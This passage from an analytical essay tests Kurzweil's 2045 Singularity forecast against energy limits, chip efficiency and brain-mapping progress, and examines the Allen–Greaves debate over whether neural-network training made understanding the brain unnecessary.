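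In 2016 *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* forecast that energy efficiency would reach the Landauer limit within 15 to 60 years. It assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, its average rate since 1946. But *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for graphics processors over the previous fifteen years. At that rate, chips would need until the 2080s to achieve all the efficiency gains that Forethought finds are still possible. The Landauer limit is therefore no obstacle to ordinary progress before 2045. It is an obstacle to meeting the 2005 criterion only because that criterion requires so much computing.

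### Lloyd's bound and Kurzweil's answer

Lloyd also derived a limit on speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one state to a fully distinguishable one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise this total, because each gets less energy and runs more slowly. By Einstein's equation E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

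This limit is so high that an object lighter than a bacterium could, in principle, run at 10³⁵ cps. Nobody should expect to build such a computer, because it would have to convert all its mass into energy and control the result, and Kurzweil himself compares the conversion to a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach the limits he calculates, however ingenious they become. His result is still useful because it shows that heat will limit computer designers long before the maximum speed at which matter can compute does.

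Kurzweil discussed the heat problem at length in 2005. He accepted that spreading the work over many slow processors, as the brain does, would not be enough to solve it, and he proposed reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. A computer can do this by keeping every intermediate result until it has an answer, copying the answer, and then running the program backwards to return to its starting state. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that this works for any computation.

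Reversible computing would still produce some heat. Outputting each bit of an answer uses energy, although most programs calculate far more than they output. Random errors are a bigger problem, because correcting a wrong bit erases it. Kurzweil estimates that with one error in ten billion operations, reversible computing would reduce energy use by a factor of ten billion. That would be ample, since machines running at 10³⁵ cps would need only about 29 kilowatts to fix their errors if each correction erased one bit at the Landauer limit.

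Kurzweil supports the idea with the example of an ordinary stone. A kilogram of stone has about 10²⁵ atoms. He estimates that their positions, spins and other properties hold at least 10²⁷ bits, each of which changes 10¹⁵ times a second. The stone therefore goes through 10⁴² changes a second with no power supply, and it stays cool. If engineers could organise those changes, he argues, they would have a cool one-kilogram computer ten million times as fast as the 2005 criterion requires.

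Kurzweil's stone is weaker evidence than he suggests. Its atoms move at random, and nothing controls them, reads their states or corrects errors, which are the tasks on which a computer would spend its energy. Bennett's proof supports his case much better, because it shows that computing need not produce heat in proportion to the number of calculations. The Landauer limit therefore sets no final ceiling on the 2005 criterion. But the proof gives no reason to expect anyone to build such machines by 2045.

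### The power that each criterion needs

The 2005 criterion counts the machines that industry produces in one year, with a combined speed of 10³⁵ cps. These machines would add to the world's intelligence only if people could power them. If each calculation erased one bit at room temperature, running them all at full speed would take 10³⁵ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules a second, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is roughly fifteen times the world's current total energy use of about 2 × 10¹³ watts.

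At a thousand bits per calculation, the figure rises to 2.9 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than the roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach Earth. All of this power would become heat, which Earth would have to radiate into space on top of the Sun's heat, and the planet would become far too hot to live on.

Machines that people know how to make would need even more power. Ho and his co-authors estimated the energy efficiency of the best possible chip made with CMOS, the silicon technology behind almost all computing today. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about two hundred times better than the chips of 2023. The table shows the power in watts needed for various amounts of computing, using Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ cps for a brain.

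| Computing power | Nvidia H100 chips | Best possible silicon | Landauer limit, 1,000 bits per calculation | Landauer limit, one bit per calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human brains (10²⁶ cps) | 7 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| A thousand times as much (10²⁹ cps) | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| A million times (10³² cps, the 2024 criterion for everyone) | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
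| A billion times (10³⁵ cps, the 2005 criterion) | 7 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

Meeting the 2005 criterion with H100s would take about 400,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Forethought puts the efficiency of present chips higher, at 10¹³ operations per joule, because it allows numbers with fewer bits. At that efficiency, the multiple falls to about 60,000. Even the best possible silicon would need more than 100 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

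The 3 × 10¹⁴ watts in the last column of the table is far less than Earth receives from the Sun. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity could supply it from an area roughly the size of Australia, but with Forethought's ten bits, they would have to cover about half of the world's land.

Ho and colleagues point out that a device holding a bit with only the minimum energy would often lose it to random thermal motion, and that reliable storage probably takes ten to a hundred times as much. They also calculate that even a stripped-down circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers switches about thirty transistors per operation. Even if both figures were at the low end of their ranges, and wires and leakage used no energy, 10³⁵ cps would take about half of all the sunlight reaching Earth. For practical purposes, nobody can meet the 2005 criterion on this planet with machines that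 erase information as they compute.

Space offers more energy. Forethought estimates that collecting all the Sun's output would give a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth could. The best possible silicon would need only a tiny fraction of that output to run at 10³⁵ cps, but capturing that fraction at Earth's distance from the Sun would require collectors with more than a hundred times the area of Earth's disc. It is hard to imagine anyone building them by 2045 without the runaway progress that the criterion is supposed to measure.

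The 2024 criterion needs a thousandth as much power if all ten billion people are to extend their minds a millionfold. At one erased bit per calculation, that is about 290 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the world's present electricity supply. The best possible silicon would need about an eighth of the sunlight reaching Earth. Extending one person's mind a millionfold takes 10²² cps, which needs about 7 gigawatts on H100s, the output of around seven large nuclear reactors. The best possible silicon would reduce this to 2 megawatts. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about a million dollars a year, which some very rich people might pay but ten billion people could not.

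If Moravec's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ cps for the brain is right, every figure in the table falls a hundredfold. Even then, the best possible silicon would need slightly more power than all the sunlight reaching Earth provides to meet the 2005 criterion. Giving everyone a millionfold extension would take about ten times the world's present energy use, or about 20 kilowatts per person. Kurzweil argued that even a large error in the brain estimate would move his date by only a few years. That holds while computing keeps growing exponentially, but a hundredfold error can determine whether a target exceeds a fixed limit.

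Energy use is also a problem for Kurzweil's 2005 calculation, which depends on the price of hardware. With the best possible silicon, the $1,000 computer that he expected in the mid-2040s would draw about 21 gigawatts, and its electricity would cost roughly a million dollars an hour. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, the electricity would cost well over $100,000 a year. Long before hardware became that cheap, electricity would account for nearly all the cost of computing, and calculations per dollar of hardware would no longer show how much computing people could afford.

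### How far reversible computing has got

In a normal chip, a circuit stores a 1 by charging a small capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R. The supply applies the full voltage at once, and ½CV² of energy turns into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually instead. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) gives the loss when the rise takes a time t much longer than RC:

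energy lost = (2RC/t) × ½CV²

If the voltage takes twice as long to rise, the loss halves. The chip can then return most of the stored energy to the power supply and use it again.

This works only if the logic is also reversible. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that when an adiabatic gate erases information, it discards the whole stored charge. That dissipates about as much energy as erasure in a normal chip, which is far more than kT ln 2. To get the full saving, a designer must therefore redesign the logic so that no gate erases information.

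Kurzweil wrote in 2005, correctly, that researchers had already demonstrated reversible logic with the expected energy savings, but they have made little progress since. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, and that many of the chips worked as intended but none led to anything complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis describes the field as potentially stuck in an "infinite loop", in which funders keep paying for the same milestone.

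DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle is the inductor, the part of the power supply that stores energy between one step of the computation and the next. Ordinary inductors waste too much of that energy, so he proposes superconducting ones, which would have to run very cold. He estimates that a single layer could be enough for some control chips in quantum computers, but that a high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds. He suggests stacking the layers as manufacturers do in flash memory, but nobody has built such a stack for an AI chip.

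The most advanced attempt that DeBenedictis knows of comes from Vaire Computing, a start-up founded in London in 2021. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, calls it the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. The computation was simple, and Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* that the team put more effort into the power supply and kept the logic to adders and shift registers, which move bits along a line. Vaire plans a second chip with more competitive logic. Jon Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early chips as proof of concept.

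A 30 per cent saving is real, but the 2005 criterion requires a far larger one. To run 10³⁵ cps on all the energy that the world now uses, each calculation would have to use only about 2 × 10⁻²² joules. That is well below the Landauer limit for a single bit, and an H100 uses 3.5 billion times as much energy for one operation.

Researchers have come much closer to the limit with individual memory elements. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) used a magnetic vortex in a thin film of niobium at 4.2 kelvin. The vortex can rest in either of two nearby positions, which could stand for 0 and 1. The team moved it back and forth with an oscillating current and measured work per cycle as low as four times the Landauer limit at that temperature. A steady oscillation does not erase a bit in Landauer's sense, so the experiment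 did not demonstrate a working memory. On Earth, cooling cannot bring total energy use below the room-temperature limit, because even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy removing the heat to make up the difference.

Reversible computing saves energy by running slowly, so engineers need more chips to do the same work, which raises the cost of hardware. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that this trade-off could suit AI, which already splits its calculations among many processors. Running a thousand times more slowly could cut the energy of each calculation a thousandfold, but keeping the same total speed would take a thousand times as many chips, although these would run cooler and engineers could pack them closely. Kurzweil needs computing hardware to become cheaper faster than it ever has, yet reversible computing, his answer to the heat problem, would reduce the computing speed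 that each dollar buys. Hardware could still become cheap enough if chips became almost free to make, but no test chip so far suggests that they will.

### What engineers can build and power by 2045

Silicon chips still have room to improve. By 2014, when Markov wrote, the thinnest insulating layer in a transistor was only a few atoms thick. A few missing atoms could change how the device behaved, and current leaked through the layer. Manufacturers responded by changing the transistor's shape, wrapping the part that controls the current around a raised fin. In June 2026 IBM announced a design that stacks transistors on top of one another. It fits about 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail, roughly twice the density of the company's 2021 design.

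IBM calls this its 0.7-nanometre generation, but no part of the chip has to be 0.7 nanometres wide. The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) warns that such names no longer correspond to any physical measurement. Quiggin was right that transistors could not shrink below the size of atoms, but engineers have kept adding transistors by other means.

The efficiency gains are smaller than Kurzweil's date requires. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* describes the new design as 70 per cent more efficient than the one IBM showed in 2021. IBM expects that 2021 generation to reach wide use only near the end of the decade, eight or nine years after it was first demonstrated. If later technologies take as long, one first shown in a laboratory in 2026 will become common in the mid-2030s, leaving time for about one more such cycle before 2045.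 Anything meant to replace silicon at scale by 2045 would therefore have to work in a laboratory by about 2036.

Ho and his colleagues estimate that silicon chips can become at most about two hundred times as energy-efficient as those of 2023, in large part because of their wires. If chips used energy only to switch transistors, the central estimate would be about four times higher. But a chip also uses energy to charge the wires that connect its transistors, and shrinking a wire hardly changes the energy needed per centimetre. Better insulation between wires might cut this energy by a factor of about four at most. The estimate of the overall limit is meant to be right only to within a factor of ten. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips will reach the central estimate around 2044. Silicon can therefore probably keep improving at its present rate until about Kurzweil's date,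 but not at a much faster one.

Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. By the same researchers' figures, fetching one bit from a memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, more than thirty times as much as a 16-bit operation. An AI chip has to use each number many times after fetching it, or fetching data will consume most of its power. Kurzweil's measure counts only calculations, so it leaves out the energy needed to move data. IBM describes access to on-chip memory as one of the main bottlenecks in AI computing. It says its new design can fit 40 per cent more of this memory, a larger gain than the industry has seen in over a decade.

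Electricity supply will probably limit computing much sooner than the physics of transistors will. In March 2025 Forethought estimated that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise about a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. The AI chips that companies bought in 2025 have a total capacity of 1.5 × 10²² cps. At the H100's efficiency, they would need about 10 gigawatts to run at full speed, or 0.3 per cent of the 3,500 gigawatts that the world generates on average.

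If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year while energy efficiency improves by less than a third annually, the power needed to run each year's new chips will nearly double every year. By about 2034, the chips bought in a single year would need as much electricity as the world generates now. Electricity supply would therefore limit this growth even sooner than money would.

Chip production falls similarly short. The 2025 purchases are equivalent to about 15 million H100s, while meeting the 2005 criterion would take 10²⁰ H100s in a single year. The silicon in that many chips would cover Earth's surface about 160 times. IBM estimates that an AI chip built with its new technology could do six times as many operations as popular ones do now, but the silicon required would still cover Earth more than twenty times.

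These constraints also affect the less demanding thresholds. If money and hardware prices were the only limits, the computing capacity produced each year could reach a thousand times that of all human brains around 2050. Even with the best possible silicon, running that much computing would take about as much energy as the whole world uses today. The 2050 date therefore also depends on building a huge number of power stations, developing a technology beyond CMOS, or the brain needing fewer calculations than Kurzweil thought.

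Physical limits seem to leave room for machines far more capable than people. If AI used 30 per cent of the electricity the world generates now to run chips at silicon's estimated efficiency ceiling, it would have about 5 × 10²⁷ cps without new power stations or reversible computing. That is fifty times the capacity of all human brains by Kurzweil's estimate. By the same estimate, a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is more than three hundred times as efficient as an H100. The best possible silicon would be about nine times as efficient as the brain and could match its calculations on roughly 2 watts. If software can turn calculations into thought as well as a brain does, a data centre could hold the equivalent of millions of people working at once, long before its chips approached the Landauer limit.

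## Does more computing power bring human-level intelligence?

Kurzweil thought human-level intelligence would require the right software as well as faster hardware, and *The Singularity Is Near* has a long chapter on where that software would come from. Later events support his view that hardware alone is not enough. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for one human brain, early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in 2011, and scientists used it to simulate earthquakes and the climate, among other things, but nobody had a program that could make it think.

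### Copying the brain's methods

Kurzweil planned to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, region by region. He expected microscopic robots to eventually record neurons from inside the brain, but he did not think programmers would have to copy every connection. An engineer needs complicated equations to describe one transistor, but only a few formulas to describe a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers. Kurzweil argued that brain regions are likewise simpler to describe than the neurons in them.

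Kurzweil's best example was Lloyd Watts's model of hearing. Watts turned what biologists knew about particular types of neuron and their connections into a program with five parallel pathways that could locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil thought researchers would work through the other brain regions in the same way and understand all of them in detail by about 2025. In 2010 he again allowed two decades, this time for the brain's "basic principles of operation", in a reply that the biologist P. Z. Myers (2010) quotes in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*.

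The plan also included learning. Engineers at one of Kurzweil's companies had trained a computer to recognise speech by playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its mistakes. He expected brain scans to supply better designs for such programs, which would then learn most of what they needed to know. In *One Half an Argument*, an earlier essay published by Edge, he called the brain a critical source of knowledge for AI research but said that copying it was not the only way to build a machine with human abilities.

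### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil estimates that reproducing what a brain does takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), and that simulating its individual neurons takes 10¹⁹ cps. To get the higher figure, he counts 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. A connection takes about five milliseconds to reset, so it can carry at most 200 signals a second. That gives 2 × 10¹⁶ signals a second for the whole brain, which he rounds to 10¹⁶, and he allows a thousand calculations for each signal.

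Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a more careful attempt. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. The method he trusts most also counts signals between neurons, but it uses their average rate, because most neurons are silent most of the time. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and 1 to 100 operations per signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ operations a second, and the high ones give 10¹⁷.

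Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent. The Landauer limit gives some support for a ceiling near 10²¹, because it implies that a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from one brain region, like those of Moravec and Kurzweil, since the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

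The table shows how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would supply each amount, at 10¹⁵ operations a second and $26,000 per chip.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100 chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not enough (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $26,000 |
| The brain's functions (Kurzweil) | 10¹⁶ | 10 | $260,000 |
| Top of the plausible range (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁷ | 100 | $2.6 million |
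| Individual neurons (Kurzweil) | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | $260 million |
| Under 10 per cent chance of needing more (Carlsmith) | 10²¹ | 1 million | $26 billion |

Kurzweil's figure has held up well. It falls inside Carlsmith's range and is, if anything, cautious. Even the figure in the last row is less than a tenth of the AI computing power that companies bought in 2025. But if that figure were right, machines would need 10⁵ times as much computing power to match a brain. At Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time, they would meet the 2005 criterion 22 years later.

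All these numbers measure only the speed of calculation, not memory or the movement of data. They also apply only if somebody already has the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded an institute for brain research, thought the software would take far too long. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an article in *MIT Technology Review* that answered Kurzweil's book in its title, *The Singularity Isn’t Near*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into premises, roughly as follows:

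1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. Programmers can get the software by understanding the brain scientifically, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045, because they have barely begun and progress in brain science is not accelerating exponentially.
4. Duplicating a brain is unlikely by 2045, because even a perfect scan is useless without knowledge of how the parts behave.
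5. Building an equivalent from scratch is unlikely by 2045, because AI research is far from the goal and shows no steady exponential progress either.

Kurzweil accepts the first premise, and hardly anyone disputes the second. The argument depends on the other three, which Allen and Greaves support with what they call the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that understanding the human brain "is getting harder as we learn more". They also point out that important discoveries, such as neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself), do not arrive on schedule.

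They compare duplication to simulating a bird's flight, an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also uses. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because a programmer would also have to know how the muscles, feathers and nerves work together.

AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves never measure how far researchers have to go or how fast they are moving. If little work remains, even slow progress could still get them there by 2045. Myers makes the same complaint about Kurzweil, who gives no starting value for his exponential growth in knowledge of the brain, so in 2011 both sides were arguing about the speed of progress without having measured it.

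Another difficulty is that the argument works only if all three routes fail. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that each will fail by 2045, and that the three are independent. The chance that all of them fail is then 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, which makes only a weak case against Kurzweil's date. To be 90 per cent sure overall, they would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each. Allen and Greaves could reply that the routes are not independent, because the complexity brake slows all of them. That reply works only if every route depends on understanding the brain or the mind.

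### Kurzweil's reply and the genome

Kurzweil replied about a week later in the same magazine. *Kurzweil responds* (2011) opens by complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was paraphrasing. The rest of the reply is more useful, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes it at length.

Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil replies that most scientific laws aren't either, and compares his own to thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but a gas as a whole behaves very predictably. The comparison is too favorable to him, because a thimbleful of gas contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules, enough for their irregularities to average out almost perfectly, while a few large companies make most of the decisions about chips. The regular trends he could cite were also limited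 to computing and scanning equipment, and did not include the understanding of cognition.

He also says that Allen misdescribes his plan as simulating a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. His plan is for researchers to study types of neuron in detail, learn how the larger modules connect, and use the results as "biologically inspired methods" for AI. He adds that much of AI had so far progressed without real insight into how the brain performs the same tasks.

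Allen and Greaves had stressed how much one neural structure differs from another. Kurzweil replies that if every structure and circuit in the brain were unique, the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to write down, but the genome it comes from is far smaller.

The human genome has about three billion base pairs of two bits each, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. About half of that concerns the brain, which he equates to a million lines of code. He argues that so little information can produce a brain with 100 trillion connections because the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. In *One Half an Argument*, he adds that much of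 the early wiring is random and organises itself as a child encounters the world.

Myers, a biologist, calls Kurzweil's premise "utterly false" in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argues that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them, and that the brain takes shape through interactions among billions of cells, each with its own history and surroundings. His example is RHEB, a small protein active in the brain. By Kurzweil's arithmetic it amounts to about 12 bytes, but biologists had to run experiments to learn how it interacts with other proteins, because nobody could have read that from its sequence.

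Kurzweil protested that he had offered the genome only as a measure of complexity, not as a method. Myers replied that it fails as a measure too. The number of transistors in an Intel processor does not show that operating systems and computer games are simple, and a perfect copy of the processor would not include software such as the game *Halo*.

Information theory can settle part of this quarrel. If a brain develops from a genome by fixed rules in some environment, then

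information in the brain ≤ information in the genome + information in the rules + information from the environment

Kurzweil's 25 million bytes cover only the genome's contribution to the brain. Chemistry supplies the rules of development, including how proteins fold and how cells stick to one another. Myers is right that a programmer who wanted to grow a brain in software would have to write down those rules and compute their effects, which an embryo doesn't have to do. But Kurzweil allows that experience adds a great deal of information (by a factor of about a billion, he says in 2005), and he notes that AI systems can learn from experience too. *Halo* is a fair analogy for what a brain learns, but nobody needs to design that part if the machine can learn it.

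Neither of them gives enough weight to the difficulty of finding the right program. Even if a program of 25 million bytes could produce a mind, it would be one of 2 to the power of 200 million possible programs of that length, so knowing that it is short helps very little in finding it.

The neuroscience behind Kurzweil's point about repetition is also uncertain. Myers agrees that the cortex has broad arrays of similar elements, but he says the differences between individual neurons matter. According to *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, researchers have looked hard for a single computation that the cortex repeats everywhere, but they have not agreed on what it might be.

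### Brain mapping and emulation by 2026

Kurzweil expected researchers to have working models of every region of the human brain by the mid-2020s. They did not have them by 2026, though they had a complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain.

A wiring diagram of this kind, or connectome, records every neuron and its connections. *Male CNS Connectome*, from Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, describes one covering the brain and nerve cord of a single male fruit fly. Google worked on it with Janelia, and Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented it in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. It contains 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took ten years, according to BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*. Hobbyists have since trained simulated networks with the fly's wiring to play the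 video game *Doom*. They had to train the networks because the wiring alone did not determine what the networks could do.

Researchers have so far mapped only pieces of mammal brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so other scientists could compare the neurons' wiring with their activity. The mapped volume is about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain and less than a millionth of a human's.

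These maps provide the baseline that Myers asked for. In 1986 biologists published the first complete wiring diagram of an animal, a worm with 302 neurons. Getting from there to the fly's 166,000 neurons took forty years, or one doubling every 4.4 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 520,000 times as many as the fly, so a human map would take 19 more doublings. At the same pace, researchers would finish it around 2110. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and the pace may well improve because AI now does much of the tracing that people used to do by hand. If the number of neurons mapped doubled every year, the rate Kurzweil saw in scanners, researchers would finish around 2045, twenty years after the date by which he expected them to understand the brain.

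Brain emulation also takes more than a map. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into three kinds of work: recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building computer models from both. Even crude models can be surprisingly good. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report, and his colleagues used very simple model neurons to simulate a female fly's brain from its wiring, and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Allen and Greaves would probably have expected less. But predicting which cells take part in a reflex is still far from reproducing everything a fly does.

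Meanwhile, neuroscientists are still mapping the brain's basic regions. Most atlases divide the mouse's motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, into two areas. In September 2026 a Swiss and American team that included researchers from Allen's own institute divided it into sixteen. Liu (2026), in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* ("most detailed map of the mouse motor cortex completed"), reports that the team analysed 547 experiments that traced where the motor cortex sends signals. Two other methods, which followed single neurons and compared cell types, gave the same sixteen areas. The team also found that the two traditional areas send signals to the brainstem and spinal cord in parallel, contrary to the older view that one ranks above the other. The Allen Institute's *Mapping the motor cortex* calls the study the most detailed look yet at the region.

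A study that divides two brain areas into sixteen is what one would expect if the complexity brake exists, but it does not prove that it does. Much of the delay could equally be due to the time and money needed to slice and image brain tissue. Either way, Allen and Greaves were right about the routes to human-level intelligence that depend on understanding or duplicating a human brain. Researchers have done neither, and at the present pace they are unlikely to do either by 2045 without a great deal of help from AI.

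### Software that nobody wrote

Allen and Greaves were wrong about building intelligent software from scratch. They wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". A year later, a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a large artificial neural network, and over the following decade such networks became the dominant method in most of AI.

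A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the calculation takes in some text and assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. At the start the weights are random, so the guesses are useless. Training then repeats a simple procedure. The program looks up the word that actually came next and computes a penalty,

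L = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to that word. The penalty is zero if p was 1 and grows as p shrinks. The program then changes every weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty,

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a model that predicts text well, and to do that it has to pick up grammar, facts, some arithmetic and a good deal about how people reason. Developers then train it further on conversations, on human ratings of its answers, and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

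This procedure does not require a theory of cognition. The engineers have to understand the training method, but they do not need to know how the finished model translates a sentence or finds a bug, and mostly they do not know. By 2026 such models could converse on almost any subject, write software and prove theorems. The complexity brake slows efforts to understand a system, so it had much less effect on engineers who could build these models without understanding how they work.

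Lincoln Cannon came close to this answer in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), where he argued that engineers can simulate systems they do not understand. But he was thinking of scanned brains, and on that subject Allen and Greaves had the stronger argument.

In 2010 Myers named protein folding as an unsolved first step towards simulating how a brain develops. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's final shape, by training a network on known structures. Myers correctly predicted that no computer would be able to derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence by 2020.

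Kurzweil asked how much computing power a machine needs to run a mind, but Carlsmith points out that creating the software through training takes far more. One image-recognition network uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computing power and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Hardware therefore matters much more than Allen and Greaves allowed, because a company can get some of its software by buying more chips.

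The amount of computation used to train GPT-4 is not far from what Kurzweil's figure for the brain would suggest. At 10¹⁶ cps, a brain performs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations in its first twenty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The match is loose, since Carlsmith's range would allow a human figure from a thousand times lower to ten times higher, and GPT-4 read far more text than any person could. Still, machines with broad abilities appeared at about the time developers could afford to train them with brain-like amounts of computing. Moravec's argument in the 1990s that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" now looks better than Kurzweil's reliance on brain scans.

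More computing does not raise ability in proportion, however. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that ten times as much computing, used well, lowered a language model's average prediction error by about a tenth. If that pattern continued for another billionfold increase, the error would fall to roughly a third of its starting value. Small reductions in error have sometimes brought large gains in what models can do, so the error is not a direct measure of intelligence. But the pattern gives no reason to think that the billionfold increase in calculations in Kurzweil's 2005 criterion would mean a billionfold increase in intelligence.

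### How much credit Kurzweil deserves

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI could turn out to be right even though he was largely wrong about how it would come. Similarly, someone might predict that a friend will arrive at six because the train gets in then. If the train is cancelled and the friend gets a lift and still arrives at six, the prediction was correct, but it isn't evidence that the person knows about trains.

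Part of Kurzweil's reasoning matched what happened. He said that computing would become cheap enough for machines to match the brain's capacity in the 2020s, and cheap computing made large networks possible. He was also right that a fairly compact design could acquire most of its abilities by learning. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 96 nearly identical layers, and a programmer can write a network of that type in a few hundred lines of code. GPT-3's 175 billion learned weights take up about 350 billion bytes. This resembles Kurzweil's picture of the brain, in which a small genome describes a structure that is repeated many times and learning supplies most of the detail, whether or not that picture is a good one.

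Kurzweil can also fairly say that he never called the brain the only route to the software. But in 2005 he described reverse-engineering the brain as the most compelling route, and the growth rates he gave for software were those of brain scanners and databases. If other routes would have done as well, those growth rates were never good evidence for 2029. He deserves considerable credit for his hardware forecasts and for his confidence that learning machines would work, but not much for the timetable that connected the two.

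Allen and Greaves also have a mixed record. They were right about two of their three routes, but their main argument failed because one workable route was enough.

The failure to work out how the brain thinks still matters, despite the success of AI. People who want to build a machine that thinks can now ignore how neurons do it, but connecting the neocortex to computers in the cloud, as the 2024 criterion requires, depends on knowing which signals to send to which cells and how to interpret the signals that come back. That is the part of Kurzweil's programme that is furthest behind.

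## Human-level AI by 2029: the bet, the evidence and rival forecasts

Kurzweil may still be right about when human-level AI will arrive, although he was mostly wrong about how researchers would build it. His first milestone is human-level AI by 2029, which leaves sixteen years for machine engineers to bring about the Singularity by 2045. If human-level AI arrived in 2040 and the rest still took sixteen years, the Singularity would slip to 2056.

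Human-level AI by 2029 is the first part of Kurzweil's forecast that anyone can check soon. At the end of 2026 the deadline was three years away, and Kurzweil had a bet on it with written rules. Meeting the deadline would not confirm the 2045 date for the Singularity, and missing it by a year or two would not weaken the case for that date much.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

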